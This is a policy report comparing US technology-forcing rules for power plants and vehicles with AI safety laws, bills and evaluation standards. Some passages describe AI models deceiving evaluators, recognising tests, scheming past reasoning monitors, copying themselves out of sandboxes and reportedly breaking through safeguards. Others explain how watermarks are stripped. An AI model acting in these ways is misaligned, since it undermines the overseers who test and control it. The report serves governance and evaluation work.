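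On the other side, CATF and NRDC (2025) argued that EPA was right in 2024 and that its proposal to repeal the rule invented a new and unlawful test for whether a technology has been demonstrated. The Sabin Center, a climate law centre at Columbia University, also called the agency's new finding erroneous. The 1973 cases give these groups some support, since the court upheld the acid limits on thin evidence and the 2024 rule gave industry almost eight years of lead time. However, the acid companies had accepted the technology, while the power companies' allies reject carbon capture itself as the basis for the rule.

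EPA changed its position when the presidency changed hands. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it turned down requests to reconsider the standards, which a Federal Register (2025) notice recorded as remaining "in place and undisturbed". Five months later, EPA (2025) proposed to repeal all greenhouse gas standards for power plants or, alternatively, mainly those based on carbon capture. It adopted the narrower version in September 2026. The National Law Review's *EPA Repeals Power Plant Carbon Pollution Standards* (2026) lists three findings about 90% capture at existing coal plants: nobody had adequately demonstrated it, its costs were unreasonable, and plants could not meet the limits by 2032. EPA (2026) estimated in its fact sheet that the repeal would save up to $310 billion.

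According to the National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026), some milder requirements remain: efficiency standards for new gas turbines and 2015 standards based on partial carbon capture at new coal units. EPA has proposed repealing these too, arguing that section 111 gives it no authority over power-plant greenhouse gases.

The partial repeal was due to take effect on 16 November 2026. Environmental groups sued within hours of its publication, and 21 states followed on 1 October (Boston 25 News, *States and cities sue over Trump's EPA eliminating rule that limits emissions*). The court had not ruled on the merits by 3 November (Jones, 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*).

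EPA reached opposite conclusions in 2024 and 2026 about whether carbon capture was ready, although the statute and the main projects were the same. It may have deliberately based its reversal on technical findings. Since 2024, US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, but the National Law Review explains that they still give weight to its technical findings. An AI law that borrowed the statute's words "adequately demonstrated" would give each new administration considerable power to decide which safeguards qualify.

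### Airbags

Under the 1966 Act, a vehicle safety standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and be stated in objective terms. Courts enforced all three requirements early on. In 1972, a federal appeals court set aside a rule that required retreaded tyres to meet the specifications for new ones, because the Department of Transportation had not adequately investigated whether this was practicable.

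In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*, also from 1972, another appeals court reviewed a rule on passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without any action on their part. At the time, this meant airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers said that airbags were not ready, but the judges held that Congress had allowed the department to require technology still in development. The decision was an early judicial approval of a technology-forcing rule.

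The rule failed instead because its compliance test was not objective. The judges said that such a test must give the same result when repeated under the same conditions, and must rely on instruments rather than opinion. The department had specified its crash-test dummy so loosely that two dummies could both meet the specification and produce different readings, so a carmaker could not know whether its car was legal.

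The dispute continued through several administrations. General Motors sold roughly 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, too few to estimate firmly how airbags affected deaths. In 1976, the Secretary of Transportation suspended the requirement and proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars. His successor reinstated the requirement in 1977, with deadlines from the 1982 to the 1984 model years, and estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's vehicle safety agency, repealed the requirement in 1981.

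NHTSA withdrew the rule because carmakers now planned to fit automatic belts to almost all new cars, and owners could detach most of these belts. Insurers sued. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously held that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The justices accepted that an agency may withdraw a rule when it has serious doubts about whether the rule works, but said it must explain those doubts from the evidence. Judges review a repeal by the same standard as a new rule, so the explanation for the carbon capture repeal matters a great deal.

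The department issued a new passive-restraint rule in 1984, and in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. That deadline came almost 25 years after cars with airbags were first sold to the public.

By then, researchers could measure the effect of airbags in actual crashes. In a 1996 evaluation for NHTSA, Charles Kahane compared, among other comparisons, drivers who had an airbag with front passengers in the same car who did not. The passengers served as a control because both people experienced much the same impact. He found that airbags reduced a driver's risk of death by about 11% across all types of crash. NHTSA later estimated that frontal airbags saved 2,790 lives in 2017, far fewer than the annual figure from 1977. The two numbers are not directly comparable, partly because the 1977 figure included automatic belts and many more people now wear ordinary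 belts.

Field data also revealed a harm that the compliance test had missed. The test used a dummy the size of an average man, without a seat belt, in a crash at up to 30 miles per hour. An airbag strong enough to stop that dummy could kill a child or a small adult sitting close to it, even in a minor collision. NHTSA attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags in low-speed crashes. It allowed less powerful airbags from 1997, and in 2000 it added tests with dummies representing small women and children.

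The history of airbags supports both sides of the argument about early mandates. Airbags saved lives, so people died because of the delay. But requiring them in every car in the 1970s, tested with the same average-man dummy, might have caused the child deaths sooner and in greater numbers.

### Electronic stability control

Electronic stability control became a requirement much more easily. The system compares where the driver is steering with where the car is going, and brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. Mercedes-Benz introduced it in 1995, and other manufacturers soon offered it on some of their models. Researchers therefore had several years of crashes to study before any regulator required it.

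In Sweden, Claes Tingvall and colleagues compared cars with and without stability control in 2003. They used rear-end collisions on dry roads, which stability control should hardly affect, to adjust for how much each group drove. They estimated that cars with the system had about 22% fewer crashes overall and about 38% fewer on ice and snow, although the margins of error were wide.

NHTSA's study by Jennifer Dang applied a similar idea to American data. She compared the crashes of car models before and after stability control became standard equipment on them. She checked whether single-vehicle crashes, which often begin with a skid, had fallen relative to crashes that stability control was unlikely to prevent. For its rule, NHTSA used estimates that stability control reduced single-vehicle crashes by 34% for cars and 59% for sport utility vehicles.

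This design doesn't remove every bias. A manufacturer might have improved the tyres in the same year, for example. But such changes could explain so large an effect only if they occurred across many models and reduced mainly skidding crashes.

NHTSA made stability control compulsory in April 2007, 12 years after it first went on sale. Manufacturers had to fit it to a growing share of new vehicles from September 2008 and to all new light vehicles from September 2011. The agency estimated that stability control would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it. The cost was about $111 for a vehicle that already had anti-lock brakes. Manufacturers already planned to equip 71% of their 2011 models, so there was little doubt that they could produce the system in volume.

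The compliance test is easy to repeat. A machine turns the steering wheel through a set pattern at 50 miles per hour, and instruments record how quickly the car stops rotating afterwards. The car must also move far enough sideways, because otherwise a manufacturer could pass by making the car steer badly.

When NHTSA required electronic stability control in cars, it had no suitable test for understeer, in which a car runs wide of the bend. It therefore required the system to have the equipment to limit understeer, and required manufacturers to provide documents on request showing how it did so. The standard otherwise relied on measured performance. Legislators writing AI safety law may often need the same compromise, since they will have reliable tests for some properties of a safeguard and none for others.

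### What regulators and courts look for

Neither statute lists criteria for deciding when a measure is ready to be required, but the same three come up repeatedly in the disputes. Regulators need evidence from actual use, a test that gives repeatable results, and reason to believe that a whole industry can comply at a reasonable cost in the time allowed.

| Measure and rule | Evidence from use at the time | Compliance test | Time allowed | Outcome |
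|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual absorption at acid plants, 1971 | One US plant and many in Europe | Measured emissions at full production | None for new plants | Court upheld the main limit |
| Passive restraints in cars, 1977 | About 10,000 cars with airbags, and some with automatic belts | Crash with an average-man dummy | About 4 to 6 years | Repealed in 1981; court rejected the repeal |
| Stability control, 2007 | Several years of crashes across many models | Machine-controlled steering | About 1.5 to 4.5 years | Compulsory on all new light vehicles since 2011 |
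| 90% carbon capture, 2024 | A few plants, with interruptions | Measured emission rate | Almost 8 years | Repealed in 2026; case pending |

Strength on one criterion can partly make up for weakness on another. A long lead time lets a regulator require more than industry can do today. In 1970, Congress ordered cuts of about 90% in certain car exhaust pollutants by the middle of the decade, although carmakers then had no proven way to achieve them. It also allowed for a one-year postponement, which gave carmakers some protection if they needed longer. EPA first refused to grant it, but the D.C. Circuit ordered the agency to reconsider, and EPA then granted the extra year with interim limits. The deadline made manufacturers develop catalytic converters, which they fitted to most 1975 models.

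Giving companies more time to comply does not fix a bad test for compliance. In the 1973 air pollution cases, the D.C. Circuit reviewed an EPA limit on how much a smoke plume could block the view behind it, which trained inspectors judged by eye. The court thought this method might help to spot possible violations, but wanted much better justification before a company could face enforcement on that basis alone. An AI rule that depended on whether an assessor found a model "sufficiently safe" would have the same weakness.

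The courts examined cost less closely. In both 1973 cases, EPA had to consider what its limits would cost, but it did not have to prove that the benefits of cleaner air, measured in dollars, were larger. Control equipment would make up about 12% of the investment in a new cement plant, and the judges accepted a study's finding that companies could pass the cost on to customers. An AI regulator could probably estimate what a safeguard costs to run, but would struggle to quantify the catastrophes it prevents.

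### Where AI differs

More than 40,000 people a year were dying on American roads when NHTSA studied stability control. Researchers could therefore detect the effect of one device within a few years, even though most cars did not have it. They cannot measure the effect of a safeguard against AI-assisted biological attacks this way. If no attack happens, the safeguard may have worked, or no capable attacker may have tried. Even if harmful incidents became common enough to count, it would be difficult to find a fair comparison, because there are few frontier developers and they usually change the model and its safeguards at the same time.

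The other difference is that attackers adapt to an AI filter, so its past results are a poorer guide to its future performance. Past crashes are a good guide for stability control because it prevents roughly the same kinds of skid each winter. Drivers may respond to the device by taking more risks, but the crash data already include that effect.

Lead time also works differently for frontier AI. Carmakers had more than four years to fit stability control to every vehicle, and the device they installed at the end was close to the one researchers had studied at the start. A frontier developer would replace its models several times in four years, and evidence from the first model might not apply to the last, just as the evidence for dual absorption did not apply to recycling plants.

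More ordinary AI harms are closer to the vehicle case. For example, attempts to use a model for fraud are frequent enough for a developer to count. The developer could introduce a new filter for some users before others and compare the amount of fraud in each group, much as researchers compared cars with and without stability control. It would need to update the results regularly as fraudsters adapted, and the results would be weak evidence about a rare attempt by a well-funded group to build a weapon.

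## What AI laws and bills require, and what they leave open

Legislators have mostly avoided the decision that EPA and NHTSA had to make. Few AI laws require a frontier developer to use a particular safeguard. Most require the developer to write a plan, follow it and report incidents, but let it choose the safeguards. The main exceptions are requirements to secure computer systems, mark AI-generated content and be able to shut a model down.

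The table sorts the main duties by form. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are state laws in California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act is a bill in Congress, and SB 1047 is a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

| Instrument | Named technique | Required result | Required process |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety mitigations | None; eight examples | Acceptable risk, by the company's own criteria | Testing and reports to the AI Office |
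| EU Code, security | Specific controls for 25 objectives | Protection against the attackers the company lists | Security reviews and reports |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | None | None | Published plan, incident reports |
| SB 315 | None | None | The same, plus a yearly outside audit |
| FRONTIER Act | None | For the largest developers, benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk | Published plan, audit, licensed verifier |
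| AI Act, Article 50(2) | Machine-readable marks | Effective and robust marks, as far as feasible | None |
| SB 942 (California) | Hidden marks and a detection tool | Marks that are very hard to remove, as far as feasible | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Ability to shut a model down | Reasonable care against critical harms | Written safety plan and audit |

### Eight examples in the EU Code

Measure 5.1 of the Code of Practice requires safety mitigations that are appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The text from the European Commission then gives eight examples:

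1. filtering the training data;
2. monitoring and filtering what users send to the model and what it produces;
3. changing the model's behaviour, for example by training it to refuse some requests;
4. opening access in stages, perhaps to vetted users first;
5. offering tools that other people can use to reduce the risk;
6. techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" about the model's behaviour;
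7. techniques for safe interaction among AI agents, such as a way to identify each model;
8. "other emerging safety mitigations", such as ways to make a model's written reasoning transparent or to stop it from subverting its other safeguards.

None of the eight measures is compulsory. Compliance depends on whether the measures a signatory uses keep the risk acceptable, not on how many it uses.

The examples also differ widely in maturity. Developers routinely filter requests and train models to refuse, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a quantitative guarantee for the behaviour of a whole frontier model. Only the last item is described as "emerging", although quantitative guarantees are arguably further from practical use than reasoning monitors. A company would be mistaken to treat the list as a guide to what works.

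Measure 5.1 is a result rule in form, and the Code partly limits how a signatory defines the result. For most risks, the company must set measurable tiers based on what its models can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. It must add a safety margin that allows for people getting around its mitigations or switching them off. If the risk is not acceptable under these criteria, the company must reduce it before going ahead with the model. But the Code doesn't set a figure for any tier or margin, so two companies could accept quite different levels of risk.

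Signatories must also tell the AI Office about each mitigation's limitations. The Code gives the example of training a model on samples of bad behaviour, which can make later bad behaviour harder to spot.

Monitoring of written reasoning appears only as an example, but the drafters took some care to keep it possible. The item on training data mentions removing material that might cause a model's written reasoning to misrepresent what it is doing. Another measure lists reasoning becoming harder for people to read as an example of a change that signatories should report. These provisions help regulators notice if the method is becoming less useful, but don't require anyone to rely on it.

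### Detailed rules for testing, without a named test

The Code is much more specific about who tests a model and with what resources. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. A tester might qualify by having a doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method or having three years of relevant work experience. Testers must have adequate access, which can include access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The company must also send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

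Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. If they found nobody, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

These process rules make a good test more likely, but they do not specify the test. NHTSA specified the steering pattern and speed for testing stability control, so every carmaker had to pass the same test. By contrast, two AI companies can both follow the Code while testing for the same biological risk with different questions, experts and pass marks.

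### Why the Code names security controls

For security, the Code does name techniques. Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its defences should stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. Measure 6.2 then requires the controls in Appendix 4, which pairs each of 25 objectives with one or more specific controls. For models that the company has not released, they include:

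- a secure register of every device and location that stores the model's weights;
- encryption of stored weights with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a dedicated chip;
- permission to reach the weights only for people and software that need it, enforced by multi-factor authentication and checked at least every six months;
- isolated environments, or sandboxes, that make it harder for a model to copy itself out of the company's systems.

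A company may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, but it has to justify the change to the AI Office. Several controls, including encryption, are also qualified by "as appropriate". Even so, a signatory that does nothing about where its weights are stored has plainly missed a named requirement, while Measure 5.1 contains no equivalent requirement.

The Code does not explain why it treats the two fields differently, but its contents suggest some reasons. Much of Appendix 4, such as email filters, software updates, background checks and a team that responds to alarms, would suit a bank or a hospital. Specialists who can test these controls already exist. The Code also asks signatories how far their security matches international standards or outside guidance, and cites a report on securing model weights by RAND, a research institute. It does not ask for a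 similar comparison of safety mitigations, probably because there is much less to compare them with.

Security objectives are also easier to state. An unauthorised person either has or hasn't copied the model's weights, although the company may not find out at once. "Harmful help" with biology is harder to define because it depends on what the user already knew and what other help was available.

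Some of the appendix is less settled than this suggests. Sandboxes are an old technique, but using them against a capable model inside the company's own network is recent. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, refers to a series of cases in 2026 in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke through their developers' safeguards. The appendix also does not specify which attackers the controls will defeat. A company that expects no attack from a foreign intelligence service could use the same list as one that does, but set a lower goal.

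The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties took effect. According to a guide to frontier AI rules by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the Code. Companies that have not signed, such as Meta, must show that they comply by other adequate means.

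It is unclear whether the AI Office has yet used these powers against a frontier developer. Incident reporting is one known difficulty. LawAI, a legal research institute, says in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, because the duty to report depends on how a single definition is read. Both incidents happened before the AI Office could enforce the rules, but the same definition still applies.

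Underreporting leaves regulators with less evidence when they later decide whether to require a safeguard. NHTSA could study skids because police recorded crashes independently of carmakers, whereas the AI Office depends largely on developers to report safeguard failures.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to describe in its framework how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law does not list these standards or practices. A practice counts as "industry-consensus" if the industry accepts it, so a weak method can qualify. Because the law requires a description of an approach, a developer could arguably comply by explaining why it had not adopted a particular standard.

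New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. METR describes it as close to the California law, although it requires a more detailed framework and gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days unless people are in imminent danger. The extra detail helps outsiders compare companies, but each company still chooses the safeguards its framework describes.

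In California, a company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and METR says the other two states have similar penalties. These fines make a voluntary promise binding, but they also give companies a reason to promise less. It is harder to prove that a developer broke a commitment to "appropriate monitoring" than a commitment to review every alarm within an hour.

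Illinois's SB 315 adds an independent audit. The law also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. From then on, each large developer must hire an auditor every year who knows frontier model safety, follows generally accepted auditing standards and has no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

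METR points out that this is an audit of procedure: the auditor checks whether the company wrote, published and followed its framework. The law does not require the auditor to assess whether the models are safe. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test a filter against biological misuse every month. If it runs all 12 tests in a year and the filter fails half of them, the auditor could still find that the company complied, unless the framework also set a pass mark. The words "generally accepted" apply to the auditing methods, which are old, and not to the safeguard being audited.

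### Verifiers in California and Congress

California's SB 813 and AB 1405 of September 2026 concern the people who check a developer's work. Under SB 813's original 2025 text, the state attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models. Each body would propose its own method for judging whether a developer had reduced risk enough, and certification would give the developer some protection in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 began as a plan for a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct. Neither original text specified which safeguards developers should use. They supplemented SB 53 with recognised assessors, whose methods could in time become standard practice.

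The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a more detailed version of the same idea. The bill covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it divides their duties by three sizes of company. Every covered developer must publish a report when it releases a model. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending during the previous three years, must also publish a framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows that framework. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must hire a licensed independent verifier.

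The framework must cover how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". This wording is slightly broader than California's, but it also requires wide acceptance. The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, with a review at least yearly. The Under Secretary could therefore name a technique by regulation even though Congress had not.

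The verifier's job goes further than an audit in Illinois, because it has to judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate. It would work as follows:

1. An organisation applies for a licence with a plan that sets out the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use, and how it will keep them up to date.
2. The Under Secretary grants the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.
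3. The verifier assesses the developer continuously, including its internal use of models, and reports at least every six months.
4. If the report recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

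The bill therefore does not set a test that might soon be out of date. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if technical change has made its methods obsolete. The licence must also be revoked if models the verifier has verified turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to act.

The standard is difficult to apply. A developer must reduce risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. There is no agreed way to estimate the probability that a model will help to kill more than 50 people, which is one of the bill's thresholds for a catastrophe. Estimates of a model's benefits may be just as uncertain. Two competent verifiers could look at the same evidence and disagree, and the bill relies on the Under Secretary's rules to limit such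 differences.

It's also unclear how far developers would have to follow the verifier's advice. The section on verification penalises a developer that fails to respond to a report or misrepresents what it has done, but it does not expressly penalise one that responds on time and declines to make the recommended change. The Under Secretary could fill this gap by regulation, and the Secretary could act in an emergency.

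Outside experts would see only part of the evidence, because developers would publish redacted reports and the government's versions would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. There are good security reasons for this, but the restrictions would make it harder for anyone to do what Ralph Striker did with EPA's cement data.

Six members of the House, three from each party, sponsored the bill as H.R. 9925. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July 2026, and the legislative tracker LegiScan listed no later action in September (*US HB9925*, 2026). The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress and that their leaders have called for legislation on AI.

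### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's outline

Two federal proposals from the autumn of 2026 have links to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and they point in different directions.

The earlier one is a draft bill from October, and most of what is publicly known about it comes from a critic, Charlie Bullock of LawAI. According to Common Dreams, Bullock said that industry wrote the draft and Anthropic's lobbyists promoted it. As described, the draft would override some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if the model posed imminent catastrophic harm. This would narrow the government's power to act on ordinary evidence that a safeguard was weak.

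Anthropic's chief executive published a stricter plan on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it "an early outline" and builds it on five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would run compulsory tests. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the plan, the tests would cover biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and would include attempts to steal model weights.
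- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- **A speed limit.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones.
- **Pacing.** Government could block training or use of a model whose abilities had passed set thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes it.

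The first three are process rules, although the tests would come with a power to stop a release. The pacing principle is a result rule, and no standard measurement for it exists yet. Regulators can score a model's ability to find software flaws, but they would also need a score for safeguards and a way to decide how much protection matches a given level of ability.

The speed limit is the most exact proposal because anyone can check the wait by counting days. But the right number of days is uncertain. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic will wait only 14 days for now and may lengthen the period. A fixed wait also doesn't determine what a company does with the time.

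Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which is hard to reconcile with the October draft. In the newsletter commentary *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also reads the plan as setting a minimum. InfoCom adds that companies would remain liable for harm even if they had followed the new rules.

The outline follows a broader move by developers from disclosure towards testing. In June, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported the three state laws but that transparency was no longer enough, and proposed a regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found OpenAI's proposal far more specific about overriding state laws than about measurement methods, thresholds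 or assessors, all of which aviation regulators have and rely on for certification.

### Marking AI-generated content

Legislators were more willing to name a technique for labelling AI-generated images, sound and text. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark such output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take account of costs, the limits of each type of content and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". As adopted in 2024, the Act applied this requirement from August 2026.

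Providers can mark AI-generated content in two main ways. They can attach metadata, a signed record of where a file came from, which is easy to add and precise, but a screenshot removes it. They can also add a watermark, a hidden pattern in the content itself. In text, for example, a secret key determines which words the model uses slightly more often, and a detector with the key checks whether those words appear more often than chance would explain.

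Watermarks work reasonably well when nobody attacks them. Google DeepMind researchers reported in *Nature* in 2024 that they had tested a text watermark, SynthID-Text, on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in how users rated watermarked and unwatermarked responses. Detection is weaker for short or factual answers, where the model has little choice of words, and after someone thoroughly rewrites or translates the text.

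Watermarks appear to hold up much worse against deliberate attacks. In 2025, Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a program that removes watermarks from images without access to the detector or knowledge of the watermarking method. It alters the parts of an image's frequency pattern where a robust watermark has to be. For the most resistant kind of watermark they tested, the best detection rate fell to 43%.

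A better watermark may not solve the problem. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can withstand every attacker with ordinary resources. The attack needs one tool that makes small random changes to a text or image and another that checks whether the quality has dropped. The attacker keeps the changes that don't lower the quality and repeats this until little of the original pattern is left. The proof depends on assumptions about both tools, but existing AI models can already do both jobs roughly.

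The meaning of "as far as this is technically feasible" therefore depends on what kind of damage a mark is expected to survive. Providers can make a mark that survives the compression a social network applies to a photograph, but on present evidence they cannot make one that reliably survives a skilled person's attempt to remove it. If a court considers only accidental damage, providers have a standard they can be found to have breached, whereas if it considers deliberate removal, they have to do only what current technology allows.

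The Commission's first draft of a separate code of practice on marking, from December 2025, accepted that no single technique was enough and called for using signed metadata and a hidden watermark together. This helps when a mark is removed by accident, since a screenshot that removes the metadata may leave the watermark, but a determined attacker can remove both.

California passed a similar duty in SB 942, which applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must offer a free detection tool and include a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". Researchers have not shown that a disclosure can be made this hard to remove, but the final clause limits the duty to what is technically feasible. A provider that learns a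 licensee has disabled the disclosure must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

AB 853, from 2025, delayed the start of SB 942 to August 2026 and extended the scheme to other companies. From 2027, large online platforms must look for data about a file's origin that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. Where feasible, they must also not knowingly strip such data. Because this rule relies on an existing technical standard, it is easier to enforce than a requirement for a mark that nobody can remove.

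A mandatory mark may still help newspapers, search engines and ordinary readers, because most people who share an AI-generated picture don't try to remove the mark. It protects much less against organised fraud or propaganda, because the people behind it can remove the marks or use a downloadable model that never adds them. People may also wrongly assume that an unmarked image is genuine.

### Shutting a model down

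SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to be able, before training began, to "promptly enact a full shutdown." The bill left the method to the developer. A full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, including modified versions. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer. Developers would also have had to state in a written plan when they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure.

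Much of the work of shutting down a model on a company's own servers is ordinary engineering, since companies already stop programs, withdraw passwords and disconnect machines. The shutdown duty had to be limited to copies under the developer's control because nobody can switch off weights that thousands of people have downloaded. That limit would also have excluded stolen copies, so a developer could have complied fully and still been unable to stop the model in the case where stopping it mattered most.

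Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He did not base the veto on a finding that shutdown was technically immature.

The federal proposals of 2026 focus on who can order a halt to a model's development or use. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would normally also cover versions made by further training. The department would first have to apply any methods the Secretary had already published for assessing such a risk, but the Secretary could act without having published any.

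An emergency order could also depend on whether specified safeguards were in place. For example, the Secretary might suspend a model until its developer added a filter or moved the weights to a more secure system. The government could then require one company to use a particular technique, at short notice and based on the facts of one case, even though Congress had declined to make it a general requirement.

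Amodei's outline would let government block a model for unacceptable risk after a defined administrative process, without waiting for an emergency. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes further. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. The permanent ban would apply however good a model's safeguards were, but officials would still need a test for whether a model surpasses human intellectual abilities.

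## What counts as evidence that an AI safety technique works

Most AI laws let developers choose their own safeguards, so regulators, auditors and courts will often have to judge the evidence developers offer for their choices. The EU Code of Practice probably contains the most detailed legal standard for this evidence. Academic researchers, a British government institute and OpenAI have proposed other standards, which differ mainly in who does the testing, who can check it and how long a result stays valid.

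### The Code's standard of rigour

The Code published by the European Commission requires signatories to carry out model evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour", which means that evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. To test a program that monitors a model's written reasoning, for example, a developer could give the model 400 tasks and, in half of them, instruct it to pursue a harmful plan while appearing to do the work. The developer would then count how many plans the monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm.

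Internal validity means the result is as accurate as scientifically possible within the test. The Code's glossary lists ways to show this, such as using a large enough sample, keeping test data out of the model's training and controlling for confounding variables. In the example, if the transcripts with harmful plans were all longer than the rest, the monitor could score well just by flagging long transcripts. The developer should also repeat the test under different conditions, read individual transcripts and prevent bias in the people who label them, for example by not telling the labelers which tasks contained a plan.

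A result has external validity if it is a good guide to what happens outside the test. A developer can support a claim of external validity by recording how the test differs from real use and varying the test conditions. The monitor in the example might catch every plan that the developer planted but miss one that the model formed by itself, because a model may write more openly about scheming when it has been told to scheme. The model might also behave better than it would in real use because it recognises the test. The Code therefore requires techniques that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators.

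Reproducibility means that other people get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Developers can show this through peer review, a successful repeat by an independent team or secure release of the test materials to the AI Office. A developer could therefore meet the standard without publishing its test or having anyone outside repeat it.

This standard applies to model evaluations, which usually measure what a model can do. It also covers tests of safety mitigations, because the same appendix requires signatories to evaluate how well those mitigations work. It doesn't cover security controls, which have their own reviews, or the lighter tests that signatories run between full assessments.

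The standard suits safeguards less well than it suits abilities. An unchanged model should score about the same on a biology exam next month, but a filter's score depends on who attacks it. External validity therefore requires test attackers who resemble the real ones, including people who have not yet tried to attack it. The Code partly addresses this problem by requiring evaluators to be at least as good as the likely misusers at drawing out a model's abilities.

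Findings about safeguards are also hard to reproduce. If a red team finds a weakness, the developer should fix it, and the same attack will then fail. An outside team could confirm the original finding only with access to the old version. Publishing the attack would help other researchers, but it might also help people attack models that still have the weakness.

Even the science of measuring AI abilities is young. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's score. They quote the UK AI Security Institute's view that evaluations cannot yet serve as a "certification" that a system is safe. They also discuss Righetti's suggestion that evaluators start from a result that would persuade policymakers and work backwards to a practical test. His hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether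 non-experts could create a biological weapon.

A similar trial could test a safeguard. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers to use a model with or without the safeguard, then compare how far each group got with a harmless task that needed the same skills as a dangerous one. The results would generalize better to real-world use than results from a list of forbidden questions, but the trial would be slow, and the developer might replace the model before the trial ended.

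### The UK's five steps

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has proposed a procedure specifically for safeguards against misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides it into five steps:

1. **State the requirement.** The developer turns a rule for users into a claim about its safeguards. "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks". It should also describe the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions.
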